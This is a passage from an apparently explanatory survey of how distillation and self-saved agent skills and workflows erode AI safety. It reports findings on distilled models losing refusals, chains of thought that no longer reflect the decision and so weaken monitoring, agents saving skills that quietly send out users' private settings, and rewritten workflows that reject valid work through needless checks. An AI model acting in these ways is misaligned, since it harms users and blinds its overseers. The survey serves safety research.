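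Snell, Klein and Zhong extended the method in *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022). They used it to make a model absorb instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, including the steps for adding eight-digit numbers. They also showed that new instructions could overwrite ones the model had already absorbed.

Replacing an instruction in this way takes more training because, as with a Soar chunk, deleting the original text has no effect. A developer who wants to withdraw an instruction has to decide what the model should do instead and train it to do that. Even then, the old behaviour may be as easy to bring back as the bilingual student's Korean was in the unlearning experiments.

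Developers now use a related method for safety policies. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-20B through "deliberative alignment". The model first learned to recall safety policies and reason about them in its chain of thought. It then went through reinforcement learning, with a judge model scoring its safety. A model trained this way may keep recalling an old policy after its developer changes the written one.

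### Removing the written steps

Yu and colleagues' System 2 distillation removed all the intermediate text at once. It failed on grade-school mathematics but worked for a method in which the model first rewrites a question to remove the user's opinion, which could bias the answer. The student's output doesn't include the rewritten question, so a reviewer can't inspect this step as they could with the original model.

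Deng, Choi and Shieber removed the steps gradually. They called this stepwise internalisation in their 2024 paper *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*:

1. Train the model to write every step and then the answer.
2. Delete a few tokens from the start of each chain and continue training.
3. Repeat until the chain is empty and the model goes straight from question to answer.

To multiply 12 by 34, for example, a model might write 12 × 4 = 48, then 12 × 30 = 360, then the sum, 408. Once training deletes the first line, the model has to work out 48 internally to get the sum right. By the end of training, it has to work out 360 internally too.

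GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy when the written steps were gradually removed during training. Ordinary training on questions and answers didn't get it past four digits. Mistral 7B, a larger model, solved over 50% of a set of grade-school word problems without writing any steps, but it did better when it wrote them out. Training could become unstable if the steps were removed too quickly.

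Hao and colleagues, also in 2024, used a similar schedule to replace written steps with "continuous thoughts", which are lists of numbers that the model feeds back to itself in place of words. In 2025, Bai and colleagues analysed a model that had learned multiplication through stepwise internalisation, and found that it stored the products of pairs of digits at earlier positions in the text and retrieved them when needed. Researchers can therefore sometimes recover reasoning that a model no longer writes down. But multiplication is an easy case, because the researchers knew which intermediate results to look for. It would be harder to find out whether a payment agent was still checking for holds.

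### Training on a teacher's chains

Many smaller reasoning models learned from chains of thought that a larger model wrote. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, trained a family of smaller models on about 800,000 samples from its reasoning model R1.

Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared three ways to train a reasoning model: supervised training on reasoning traces, reinforcement learning, and distillation from a stronger teacher. They compared the models trained in each way with ordinary chat models that answer without a long chain of thought. The table shows average percentages.

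| Measure | Chat models | Reasoning traces | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity on neutral prompts | 17.72 | 41.93 | 31.37 | 20.28 |
| Stereotyped responses to benign prompts | 4.91 | 4.46 | 14.40 | 10.50 |
| Correct moral judgements | 59.14 | 25.72 | 53.31 | 52.49 |
| Refusals to give a moral judgement | 0.52 | 82.73 | 15.77 | 32.00 |
| Refusals on events after training | 24.52 | 77.39 | 16.66 | 8.15 |

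Distillation kept toxicity near the chat models' level and improved privacy, but roughly doubled stereotyping. When a prompt contained people's personal details and examples that encouraged the model to reveal them, the distilled models leaked the details 49.70% of the time, compared with 96.53% for the chat models. When the examples showed refusals instead, the rates were 5.12% for the distilled models and 22.36% for the chat models.

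The last two rows of the table show that the distilled models refused far more of the ordinary moral questions, which they should have answered, but fewer of the questions about events after their training, which they had no way of knowing about. The models therefore weren't simply more or less cautious.

The three routes also overlap. The model s1.1, in the reasoning-traces group, learned from reasoning chains that DeepSeek-R1 generated, so it is a distilled model too. The good toxicity score in the last column therefore doesn't apply to distilled models in general.

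Kini and colleagues suggest that problems arise when training moves a model's outputs far from those of the original model. They measured this drift in models with 1.5 billion weights. On neutral toxicity prompts, the distilled model had drifted about as far as the one trained by reinforcement learning (357 against 346 on their scale), but average toxicity was much lower for the distilled group. The size of the drift therefore seems to be a poor guide to how harmful it is. Kini and colleagues describe their drift analysis as diagnostic, not causal, and they tested no model larger than 14 billion weights.

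Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* and drew a broader conclusion, that simple distillation of reasoning generally causes "a systematic degradation of safety alignment". In their most extreme case, the attack success rate for a Llama model with 70 billion weights rose from 7.9% to 58.6% under one kind of adversarial prompt. But "systematic" overstates these results, because distillation made two Qwen models more resistant to the same kind of prompt.

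Their scoring may also exaggerate the loss. They count a response as unsafe if either the chain of thought or the final answer is unsafe, which gives a reasoning model two chances to fail. On one test set, Qwen3-8B wrote unsafe chains 9.45% of the time and unsafe answers 11.48% of the time, so 15.63% of its responses counted as unsafe. Kini and colleagues scored only the final answers.

### Did the students skip safety training?

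Distillation may not have removed anything from some of these models. DeepSeek-R1 went through a stage of reinforcement learning with a separate safety model, trained on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's students had no reinforcement learning and no documented safety training of their own.

Some of the students also started from models that hadn't yet learned to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Li and colleagues list Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B among them. If a researcher compares such a student with a finished chat model, the student will seem to have lost safety training it never had.

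Missing safety training can't be the whole explanation, though. Qwen3-8B was also trained without the reinforcement learning its teacher received, but Yamaguchi and colleagues found it tended to refuse harmful requests. A student can apparently learn a good deal of refusal behavior from its teacher's outputs.

The opposite also happens, as Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Slow Tuning and Low-Entropy Masking for Safe Chain-of-Thought Distillation*. They trained three small models on chains of thought for ordinary reasoning problems. The table shows the percentage of safe responses each model gave to 80 harmful prompts before and after training.

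| Student | Before | After ordinary distillation | After gentler distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 55.00 | 16.25 | 68.75 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.50 | 27.50 | 42.50 |
| BLOOM-1.1B | 71.25 | 45.00 | 66.25 |

Ordinary distillation, which taught the models to reason about harmless problems, made them less safe. For Qwen, it reduced the number of safe responses from 44 to 13. A skipped training stage can't explain the drop, because each student is compared with the same model before distillation.

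Some of the safety lost in training may have come from the models' inability to write a useful answer, harmful or not. Before training, BLOOM gave the most safe responses of the three models but scored no more than about 3% on the reasoning tests.

The gentler method limits how far the weights can move in each pass through the data. If they move too far, it shrinks the change:

new weights = old weights + (limit ÷ size of change) × change

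If the weights moved by 0.5 and the limit is 0.1, the student keeps only a fifth of the change. The method also skips the half of the words in each chain that the student already predicts with the most certainty. With this method, Qwen scored 36.04% on the kind of problem it had trained on, compared with 64.51% with ordinary distillation. On other kinds of problem it did slightly better, averaging 57.10% compared with 52.16%.

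Both explanations are probably right in different cases. Some students never had much safety training, and others had some and lost it. For DeepSeek's students, the published comparisons can't show how much each contributed. To find out, a developer would have to give a student the same safety training as its teacher, either before or after distillation.

### Distilling refusals

One possible remedy for students that lack safety training is to train them on a safe teacher's responses to harmful requests. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They gave OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and trained three chat models on its responses alone, without any reasoning. They then measured the students' attack success rate on 3,150 other prompts.

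| Student | Before | Trained on all responses | Trained on simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 11.96% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.03% |

The teacher's rate was only 3.1%, yet its students became easier to attack. The increase for Llama was not statistically significant, but the increases for Gemma and Qwen appeared again when the researchers repeated the training.

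Zhang and colleagues classed about a third of o1-mini's responses as boundary responses, in which the teacher carefully discussed a sensitive subject, such as a controversial piece of history, instead of refusing outright. When the researchers removed these responses, two of the three students became safer than they had been at the start. The third, Gemma, still became less safe, but by a much smaller amount.

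A likely reason is that a boundary response depends on a judgement it doesn't contain. The teacher works out how far it can safely go and then writes a partial answer. The student sees a harmful-looking request and a helpful reply, and may learn to engage with such requests without learning where to stop. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the students amplified their teacher's weaknesses and forgot some of their earlier training. Their data selection tests only the first of these explanations, and it also shrank the training set, which may have had its own effect. The selection didn't repair the damage to reasoning. Llama's score on grade-school mathematics fell from 70.43% to 62.62% after training on all the responses, and to 61.49% after training on the simple refusals.

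*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on its own responses instead of an outside teacher's. The researchers put an instruction before each harmful prompt, telling the model that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse. They kept the responses that a separate safety model approved, then trained the model to give those responses without the instruction, which is context distillation under another name. They also trained it on its ordinary responses to harmless prompts to preserve its other abilities.

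Qwen3-1.7B's rate of harmful responses fell from 52.66% to 28.74% on one test and from 36.10% to 9.58% on another. Its average reasoning score fell only from 64.87% to 64.39%, and its refusals of harmless requests rose only from 1.2% to 2.0%.

The researchers hypothesise that a model can recognise harm even when it complies with a harmful request. Their results fit this idea but don't establish it, because the added instruction had already told the model that the prompt was harmful, so the model only had to explain why.

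### Chains written with the answer in view

In mathematics, developers usually have a model attempt each problem several times and keep the chains of reasoning that reach the right answer. If every attempt fails, some developers show the model the answer and ask it to write reasoning that leads there. This reasoning passes the same filter because it ends with the right answer.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this practice in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B write two chains for each of 935 mathematics problems, one given only the problem and one given the answer as well, with a request for reasoning that would arrive at it. They kept only chains with the right final answer, then trained one copy of the model on each set.

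| Test | Trained on chains written without the answer | Trained on chains written with the answer in view | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.9 |
| Competition problems (MATH-500) | 95.1% | 78.9% | 16.2 |
| Olympiad-level problems (AIME) | 71.7% | 44.4% | 27.2 |

Before any of this training, the model scored 95.2% on MATH-500. Training on its own unaided chains barely changed that score, so nearly all the difference between the two students comes from the other set of chains lowering it. The drop was largest on hard problems, and the two students did equally well on the easiest fifth of the MATH-500 difficulty scale.

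Kim and colleagues had left open whether shorter answers explained their similar result. Lee and colleagues tested this by cutting the unaided chains to the length of the others, and the student trained on the shortened chains still scored 95.0%.

The instruction to derive the result did more harm than access to the answer. When the model saw the answer with a neutral instruction, the loss on MATH-500 fell to about one point. When it was told to derive the result before stating it, the loss was 4.3 points.

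A model that has been shown the answer tends to state it early and then argue towards it. The answer appeared in the first 5% of the chain in 41.9% of cases when the model had seen it, and in 13.3% when it hadn't. A student model trained only on chains that gave the answer early scored 64.2%. Another student, trained on the same chains without the single line that first stated the answer, usually a little over 1% of the chain, scored 88.8%. A student trained on chains written without seeing the answer, for the same problems, scored 94.0%, so that one line accounted for most of the difference.

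The students picked up the habit. On new problems, which came without answers, they stated an answer early more often than the students trained on unaided chains. They also wrote longer chains and failed to reach an answer within the limit 7.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% for the other students.

The damage also appeared in students from other model families and in programming, where the training solutions had all passed their tests. It didn't appear on multiple-choice questions, where a model selects an answer instead of deriving one. Refusing a request may be more like selecting an answer, which could explain why *THINKSAFE* worked despite revealing the verdict, though this is a guess. The loss ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points across models, and several of these figures come from a single training run.

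The payment agent could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a company takes 1,000 invoices that it rightly paid and asks a model to explain why each one deserved payment. Every explanation may be true and pass review. But a student model trained on them could learn to start from "this invoice should be paid" and then look for supporting facts. If a supplier were on hold, the student might find a matching order and stop looking without checking for the hold.

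Developers can avoid the problem by leaving out the answer when they generate chains. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, using the answer only for problems the model had failed still lowered the score by 4.0 points.

### Length without judgement

Student models can also learn to write as much as their teacher without learning when a problem needs more reasoning. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*. The first phrase in the title comes from a Chinese story about a man who tries to copy how people walk in the city of Handan, fails, and forgets how he used to walk.

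Hu and colleagues gave problems in arithmetic, logic and everyday judgement to DeepSeek-R1, six models distilled from it and six comparable chat models. They then calculated how closely the length of each model's reasoning tracked the time people needed to solve the same problems, using times that other researchers had already measured.

| Models | Average correlation with human solving time | Average accuracy |
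|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 0.64 | 97.2% |
| Its students | 0.34 | 90.0% |
| Comparable chat models | 0.53 | 85.7% |

The students were more accurate than the chat models but worse at matching their effort to the difficulty of a problem. They used about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that the students lengthen everything they write by a fixed factor, regardless of difficulty. The figure comes from averages, though, so it doesn't show that each answer grew by that much. Hu and colleagues also compare the students' behaviour to the Einstellung effect in people.

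They attribute this to imitation. R1 learned through reinforcement learning, which rewarded a long chain of reasoning only if it led to a right answer, while its students were trained to reproduce such chains with every word weighted equally. This explanation is plausible, but R1 is also nearly ten times the size of its largest student, so the comparison can't separate the effect of training from the effect of size.

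The length of a student model's reasoning is weak evidence that it reasoned carefully. If the payment agent's teacher wrote long chains of reasoning only for suspicious invoices, an auditor could use length to decide which payments to check. This wouldn't work with a student that writes long chains for every invoice.

### Reading a student's chain of thought

A distilled model's chain of thought affects what the model does. Yamaguchi and colleagues had each of four reasoning models write five chains for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, then five responses per chain. Responses that followed the same chain varied much less than responses that followed different chains for the same prompt, so whether the model refused or complied depended partly on what it had written in the chain.

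In one of DeepSeek's students, however, much of the chain came too late to affect the outcome. The researchers picked 32 prompts for which different chains led to different outcomes, and had the model restart its reasoning from various points. The outcome was often settled after the first sentence. For one harmful request, they compared two openings with nearly the same meaning. One described the request as a question that somebody was asking, and the other restated it as a problem to work out. On a scale from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance, the first opening led to an average score of 0.00 and the second to 0.98. For a second student of the same teacher, the scores were 0.13 and 1.00. Both students may have inherited the pattern from R1.

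GPT-OSS-20B, which had explicit safety training, reached its decisions more gradually. The prompts were chosen because the chain of thought made a difference, so the students may not decide so early in general. But on prompts like these, a reviewer could read a page of sensible reasoning that had almost no chance of changing the decision.

Leading AI developers have said that reading chains of thought helps them catch misbehaviour, but that it could stop working depending on how they train their models. Distillation is one change that could make it less reliable. Suppose a company has shown that a monitor can detect from the teacher's reasoning when the teacher is about to pay a supplier on hold. The company would have to repeat that test on the student, because the student may write the same sentences about holds after it has, in effect, already decided to pay.

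## Agents that save their own skills and workflows, 2023 to 2026

An agent can also change while its model's weights stay fixed, if it keeps a library of skills, notes or plans from past tasks. What it does then depends on both the task and the library:

output = model(task + saved items retrieved for that task)

A company that tests an agent with an empty library learns how it behaves before it has saved any skills or workflows. A few hundred tasks later, the same model may respond differently to the same request. Saved items are usually text or code that a reviewer can read, but the agent may add or rewrite some of them after every task, so the review would have to be ongoing.

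### What agents save

Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the video game Minecraft, wrote a program for each new task, such as fighting a zombie. Once a program worked, Voyager saved it to a library and could call it from later programs.

Other agents save text, including two that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Agent Workflow Memory turns records of past tasks into general workflows and adds the relevant ones to the model's prompt. The version the researchers tested builds its memory once, from a fixed set of tasks. ReasoningBank updates its memory after each task, when it judges how well it did and saves short pieces of advice from both failures and successes.

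An agent can also cache a plan. It keeps the steps that solved one task, replaces details such as names and numbers with blanks, and fills in the blanks when it meets a similar task. This saves the agent from planning again, but the plan includes only the steps it took the first time. A plan saved from an invoice with no hold would include the search but no step for handling a supplier on hold. The payment agent could then run the search and still pay a supplier on hold, as it would with a habitual action sequence.

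### Compiling workflows into programs

*FlowEvo* (Ren, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that turns its successful workflows into a library of programs. When a task succeeds, the agent extracts the reusable code, works out what inputs it needs, and attaches tests where it can. It then checks that the program runs with those inputs, passes its tests and avoids banned operations. On a later task, the agent can run the program directly, show the model a summary of it as guidance, or plan from scratch.

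FlowEvo, using the small model GPT-4o-mini, completed 85.6% of the 134 test tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household game with six types of task. The best rival method completed 59.2%, and FlowEvo used about a third as many tokens. Most of the gain came from reusing skills. The agent completed 33.6% of tasks without a skill library, 38.8% when it saved skills but didn't reuse them, and 80.6% when it also reused them. In one run, it took the direct route in 101 tasks and succeeded in 99.

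The last five points came from switching off bad skills. FlowEvo compares how often tasks succeed with and without a skill, and stops using the skill if it seems to lower the success rate. In one run, it dropped a skill for moving two objects after 2 of 14 attempts succeeded with the skill and 1 of 3 succeeded without it. This is weak evidence, because the skill would have looked helpful if the one success without it had been a failure.

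The comparison also depends on what counts as success. Suppose the payment agent counts a task as successful when it pays the invoice. A skill that ignores holds will pay every time, so it will score better than careful reasoning that sometimes withholds payment. A check for banned operations wouldn't catch the problem either, because paying invoices is the agent's job.

### Harmless experience and harmful requests

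Zhao and colleagues tested whether experience from harmless tasks alone can make an agent less safe. Agent Workflow Memory built workflows from 812 ordinary tasks on WebArena, a collection of realistic websites such as shops and forums. They then tested the agent on harmful tasks from BrowserART and Agent-SafetyBench. They ran a similar experiment in SafeAgentBench, a simulated home, with 269 harmless tasks for learning and 269 hazardous ones for testing. The table shows the attack success rate before and after learning for four of the seven models.

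| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% → 50.0% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% → 23.0% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% → 61.0% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% → 77.0% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

Claude's increase on BrowserART was only six tasks out of 100, which would be weak evidence by itself. But the rate rose for every model on every test, which is hard to explain by chance.

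Agents that learned as they worked changed in a similar way. With ReasoningBank, GPT-4o's rate on BrowserART rose from 37% to 51%, and Claude's from 17% to 22%. Retrieving more saved items at once generally made agents less safe. In a longer experiment of over 800 steps, Qwen3-32B's rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to over 55% and never returned to its starting level.

A longer prompt can change a model's behaviour regardless of what it contains. A control experiment tested this explanation by replacing the saved items with an equal length of additional standing instructions. The rates on BrowserART were then 38% for GPT-4o and 17% for Claude, almost the same as before learning.

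This comparison is imperfect because the added text included clarifications and constraints that may have made the agents more careful. In the simulated home, Claude's rate fell from 30.1% to 26.8% with the longer instructions. Irrelevant text would have been a cleaner test, but the difference on BrowserART is large enough that length probably explains little of the increase.

### How to act, but not when to refrain

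The researchers think this happens because saved experience records how to act but not when to refrain. In one of their example prompts, an agent in a simulated home is told to pour water on an alarm clock and turn it on. Three saved notes above this request advise the agent to focus on the main goal, to find an object before using it, and to tolerate unnecessary steps as long as the task gets done. This advice is sensible for ordinary chores, but it doesn't help the agent decide whether to do a chore at all.

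Annotators then examined cases in which saved experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and chose the main cause of each. For GPT-4o on BrowserART, they attributed 45% of cases to saved actions that are usually harmless but were dangerous in that situation, and 50% to general procedures for completing tasks. In the remaining 5%, the saved item had mainly shown the agent how to format its answer, which let it complete a harmful task it would otherwise have failed.

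Formatting accounted for a larger share of cases in the simulated home, between 17.9% and 38.9% depending on the model. In those cases, the agent may have become more competent without becoming more willing to do harm. The attack success rate combines competence and willingness, so it overstates how much restraint these agents lost. The extra harm would still be real, since an agent that tries a dangerous task and fails is safer than one that succeeds.

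A Soar chunk can lose a check that the agent made. But an agent that learns only from harmless tasks may never have had a reason to make such a check, so even a perfect summary of its experience would leave it out.

To test saving refusals as a remedy, the researchers added 50 harmful tasks to the learning stage and controlled what the agent saved from them. When GPT-4o saved only completed harmful tasks, the attack success rate kept rising. When it saved refusals, alone or mixed with completed tasks, the rate rose much less, but the model also completed noticeably fewer harmless tasks. The researchers interpret this as a tendency to refuse too much.

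A saved refusal can be too general, just as a saved action can. If the payment agent saves that it refused an invoice but not why, it may refuse the next invoice from a supplier that isn't on hold. To avoid both errors, it has to save the condition for refusing, which is that the supplier is on hold.

### Three checks on a skill

In those experiments, the agent did harm when given a harmful task, but a saved skill can also lead an agent to do harm that nobody has asked for. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to set up a routine script that also sends private settings to an outside address, and to save this as the standard way of doing the job. Many tasks later, somebody in a new session asks for the standard scripts, and the agent writes one that sends out their private settings too.

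The benchmark contains 525 tasks in 25 episodes. In each episode, the agent alternates between three malicious tasks and three related harmless ones until it has done nine of each, then does three more harmless tasks in a new session. Every task starts in a new computing environment with a new conversation, so only the skill library can carry anything from one task to the next.

Harm reaches the new session only if the agent does three things, and the researchers checked each one separately:

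1. It writes an unsafe procedure into a skill.
2. It retrieves that skill for a later task.
3. It follows the skill and causes harm.

The tasks test three ways a skill can lose an important distinction. An unsafe procedure can get an ordinary label, such as "monitoring". A routine job, such as synchronising files, can lose its limits on which data the agent may use or where it may send them. Or the agent can save a chain of steps for collecting and sending data, then run the whole chain when a later task needs only a harmless part.

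Mao and colleagues tested four agents (Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw) with five methods of learning skills, plus a sixth built into Hermes. All 21 combinations of agent and method wrote unsafe skills. In a new session, 19 of them retrieved those skills and 15 caused harm. The highest rate of harm was 30.7% of tasks, while the rate for agents that learned no skills stayed near zero.

A single score for harm would hide some of these differences. On OpenClaw, a method called SkillOpt wrote very general unsafe skills, but the agent never retrieved them in the new session and so did no harm there. Anyone who checked only the agent's actions would think it was safe. If its developers later changed how it retrieves skills, it could start using the unsafe ones.

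Learning skills helped agents with the harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations, but it also led them to complete more of the malicious tasks in 17. A developer who compared methods only by how much work agents got done could easily choose a dangerous one.

### Where the harm came from

When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmless experience made agents more likely to carry out harmful requests. In this experiment, the new session contained only harmless requests, and agents with harmless experience rarely added harm of their own.

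A few malicious tasks may be enough to cause the problem. For two of the combinations, harm in the new session averaged 35.3% after three malicious tasks and 41.3% after nine. But the rate in the same experiment was 16.0% with no malicious tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the harmless-only experiment, where the highest rate for any combination was 5.3%. The rise after exposure is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

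Agents that met the malicious tasks early did more harm during learning, because they had more tasks left in which to use the unsafe skill. Agents that met them first did harm in 40.7% of the harmless learning tasks, compared with 19.8% for agents that met them last. Mixing harmless tasks into the same updates made little difference. The agent revised its skills to include the new experience but left the unsafe step in place.

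The benchmark also counted a completed malicious task as a success, which pushed some methods towards harm. SkillsVote learns from successful tasks, and SkillOpt used the same scoring to decide which changes to keep. EvoSkill learns from failures, so it treated a refusal of a malicious task as a failure to fix. This may help explain why EvoSkill caused harm in at least 25.3% of new-session tasks on every agent.

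A real agent could get similar feedback if its users rated it by whether it did what they asked. But this scoring can't be the whole explanation, because AutoSkill learns from every task, whether or not it succeeds, and still carried harm into the new session on all four agents, at rates between 14.7% and 29.3%.

### SafeEvolve

Mao and colleagues propose a remedy called SafeEvolve, which checks skills when the agent writes them and when it retrieves them. When the agent proposes a new skill, a critic reads it together with its history, gives it a risk score between 0 and 1, and marks any unsafe passages. Another component can delete or narrow those passages but can't add anything. SafeEvolve accepts the repaired version if it still loads and has a lower risk score. Otherwise, the original enters the library with its risk score attached.

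When a later task begins, SafeEvolve ranks the available skills:

rank = estimated usefulness − risk

For example, a skill with a usefulness of 0.8 and a risk of 0.7 scores 0.1, while one with a usefulness of 0.5 and a risk of 0.1 scores 0.4, so the agent prefers the second. If a task ends in harm, SafeEvolve counts it against every skill the agent retrieved for that task, and retires any skill whose count gets too high.

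The researchers tested SafeEvolve on OpenClaw with AutoSkill and EvoSkill. The next table shows the average results in the new session. SecureClaw and ClawKeeper are existing security tools for OpenClaw.

| Safeguard | Retrieved an unsafe skill | Caused harm | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve's controls, using only usefulness | 30.7% | 8.0% | 72.0% |
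| SecureClaw | 24.7% | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| ClawKeeper | 25.3% | 7.3% | 59.3% |
| SafeEvolve | 8.7% | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 11.3% | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve cut harm from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it made the agent less useful. During learning, the agent completed almost as many harmless tasks as before (58.0%, down from 58.4%). In the new session, its completion rate fell from 53.3% to 40.7%, probably because the repairs had removed steps it still needed. SafeEvolve-UP tries to prevent this by testing each repaired skill on a few harmless tasks before accepting it. This recovered most of the lost usefulness but let slightly more harm through.

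SafeEvolve's advantage over the existing tools is less clear. Each row of the table covers 150 tasks, so SafeEvolve's 4.0% is six harmful tasks and SecureClaw's 4.7% is seven. The agent also completed many more tasks with SecureClaw, which uses fixed security rules. SafeEvolve did much better at preventing the retrieval of unsafe skills, which could matter if a future task gave the agent more opportunity to do harm with them.

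Retiring skills reduced the share of new-session tasks the agent completed from 60.7% to 40.7%. It reduced harm only from 5.3% to 4.0%, a difference of two tasks, but it also halved how often the agent retrieved unsafe skills.

Even skills meant to protect an agent need auditing. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* that, with two of their models, over 20% of the safety tools the agents wrote for themselves initially had security weaknesses.

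### How far the results go

All 21 combinations in the skill benchmark used the same language model, MiniMax-M2.7. A model that refused more of the malicious tasks might have written fewer unsafe skills. Half of the learning tasks were malicious, and the researchers built them from patterns that had already produced unsafe skills in earlier tests. The benchmark therefore shows that an agent can carry harm forward through the skills it saves, but it doesn't measure how often this would happen in ordinary use.

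Language models also judged the results. On 450 task records that people had labelled, the main judge matched the majority label 93.3% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. Of the 270 records that people had considered harmless, it marked 12 (4.4%) as harmful. The sample deliberately included borderline cases, so the judge may make fewer mistakes on typical ones. Still, an error rate of this size could explain the differences between SafeEvolve, SafeEvolve-UP and SecureClaw, though not the drop from 21.3%.

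Removing an unsafe skill may not undo its effects if the agent has already merged its steps into other skills. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, surveyed 683 papers and found little evidence on how to repair everything that came from an unsafe item, or on whether such problems return once an agent resumes learning.

### Workflows that drift

An agent can also drift by rewriting the same workflow many times. In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) started with workflows for simple customer-service tasks at an airline, a shop and a telephone company. They then gave the agent harder tasks and had a language model rewrite the workflows when the agent failed.

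The rewriting model often added checks. Each made some sense, because a badly formed intermediate result can ruin a long task. But as the checks accumulated, the workflow began to reject valid but slightly unusual actions, and it sometimes stopped tasks that it could still have completed.

The researchers also tried reminding the rewriting model of the original workflow's goals, output requirements and methods for avoiding failure. The table shows the percentage of tasks the final workflows completed.

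| Rewriting model | Tasks | Without reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Simple | 41.8% | 52.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | Hard | 23.9% | 33.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | Simple | 46.8% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | Hard | 22.8% | 26.7% |

The reminders helped on hard tasks as well as simple ones, so harder tasks don't fully explain the extra complexity. But the table compares two ways of rewriting, so it doesn't show how much either version lost from the original workflow.

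This workflow became too cautious because the model rewriting it was responding to failures, whereas the agents that learned from harmless tasks became too ready to act. For example, a payment workflow that gained a check after every mistake might reject a valid invoice because the date was in an unusual format.

An agent with limited library space can also delete skills it still needs. In another experiment, an agent learned algebra, geometry and number theory in turn, and deleted its least-used skills when the library was full. Protecting useful older skills and merging similar ones improved its final scores by only 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points. The same deletion rule could do much more harm in the payment agent. If only 2% of suppliers are on hold, the skill for handling holds will be among the least used, and so among the first deleted.

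Removing one skill from an agent's library can also change how much another helps. In *Coalition-Aware Skill Reliability for Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed skills one at a time and measured the effect on the agent's score. One skill added 0.084 to the score when the library was complete, but only 0.018 when a related skill was missing. On a different kind of question, the same skill seemed to lower the score by 0.035, though the measurement was too uncertain to rule out that it had no effect.

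A reviewer who approves skills separately could miss this kind of dependence. The payment agent might have one skill that searches for holds and another that pays any invoice the first has cleared. If the agent deletes the search skill to save space, the payment skill could start paying suppliers on hold, even though nobody has edited it.

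## Methods for detecting a change in behaviour

If the agent deleted the search skill that its payment skill depended on, rereading the payment skill would not reveal the change. To notice such a change, a reviewer has to compare what the agent does now with what the reviewed procedure would have done. The oldest methods for making this comparison work only on rules that people can read. Others work on computer programs, small networks and, less reliably, large language models.

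### Tracing a rule to its origin

Soar records every rule firing, so a user can see how it built a chunk. The display is a graph in which each box is a rule firing and each arrow connects a rule that wrote a fact to a rule that tested it.

To check the payment agent's chunk, a user tells the explainer to record it, then looks up where each condition came from. Soar's *cmd explain* lists commands that show the extra limits the reasoning placed on variables, which variables refer to the same object, and statistics for the chunk under discussion. The statistics would show that the reasoning relied on something being absent from the substate. The user could then find Pay's test for a missing hold note and see that nothing in the chunk corresponds to it.

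The graph contains only rules that fired and contributed to the result, so it leaves out the Hold rule, which didn't fire. The user can see that Pay tested for a note, but has to search the agent's other rules to find out which one would have written it.

The statistics can also reveal a chunk that is too narrow. Sometimes an agent attaches a note to the outer state and later tests it through its old location in the substate. The chunk's conditions then lack a path to the note, so Soar searches memory for the shortest one and adds it to them. Nothing in the reasoning required that path, so the chunk may not match when the note is somewhere else. Soar counts the chunks it has repaired this way, and the explainer shows whether a given chunk is one of them. These repairs are usually harmless, because an agent whose chunk doesn't match goes back to reasoning.

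Tracing works well for checking one suspicious rule. It doesn't show which rule the agent will choose when several match, or whether a fact the agent recalled is still true. It also takes time, and few people would read all 1,263 rules that the older version of Soar learned from arithmetic.

### Checking each output of a compiler

Programmers have a similar problem, because they read source code but computers run the machine code a compiler makes from it. One solution is to prove that the compiler always works, but this is a huge job, and the proof needs revising whenever the compiler changes. In 1998, Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed translation validation, in which a separate program checks each output of the compiler against its source.

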